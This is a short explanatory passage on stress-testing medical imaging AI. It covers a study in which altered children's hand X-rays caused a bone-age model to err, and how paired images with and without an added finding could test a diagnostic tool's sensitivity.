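An earlier stress test changed how images looked rather than what they showed. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* describes how Paul Yi and colleagues rotated, flipped and inverted children's hand X-rays, moved the markers, and adjusted the brightness and contrast. A prize-winning model for estimating bone age made clinically significant errors on 57% of the altered images in one collection. Most of these edits didn't change the correct answer, but they altered the whole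 image, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to an added finding.

A hospital can compare paired images to find out whether an old fracture changes the tool's answer more than a neutral edit does. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* deliberately leaves out a comparison of the classifier's predictions on matched pairs, on the grounds that with generated images it reveals little about what the classifier has learned. That is a reasonable objection to using such pairs to explain how a model works, but the hospital can answer its simpler question without knowing what the model has learned.
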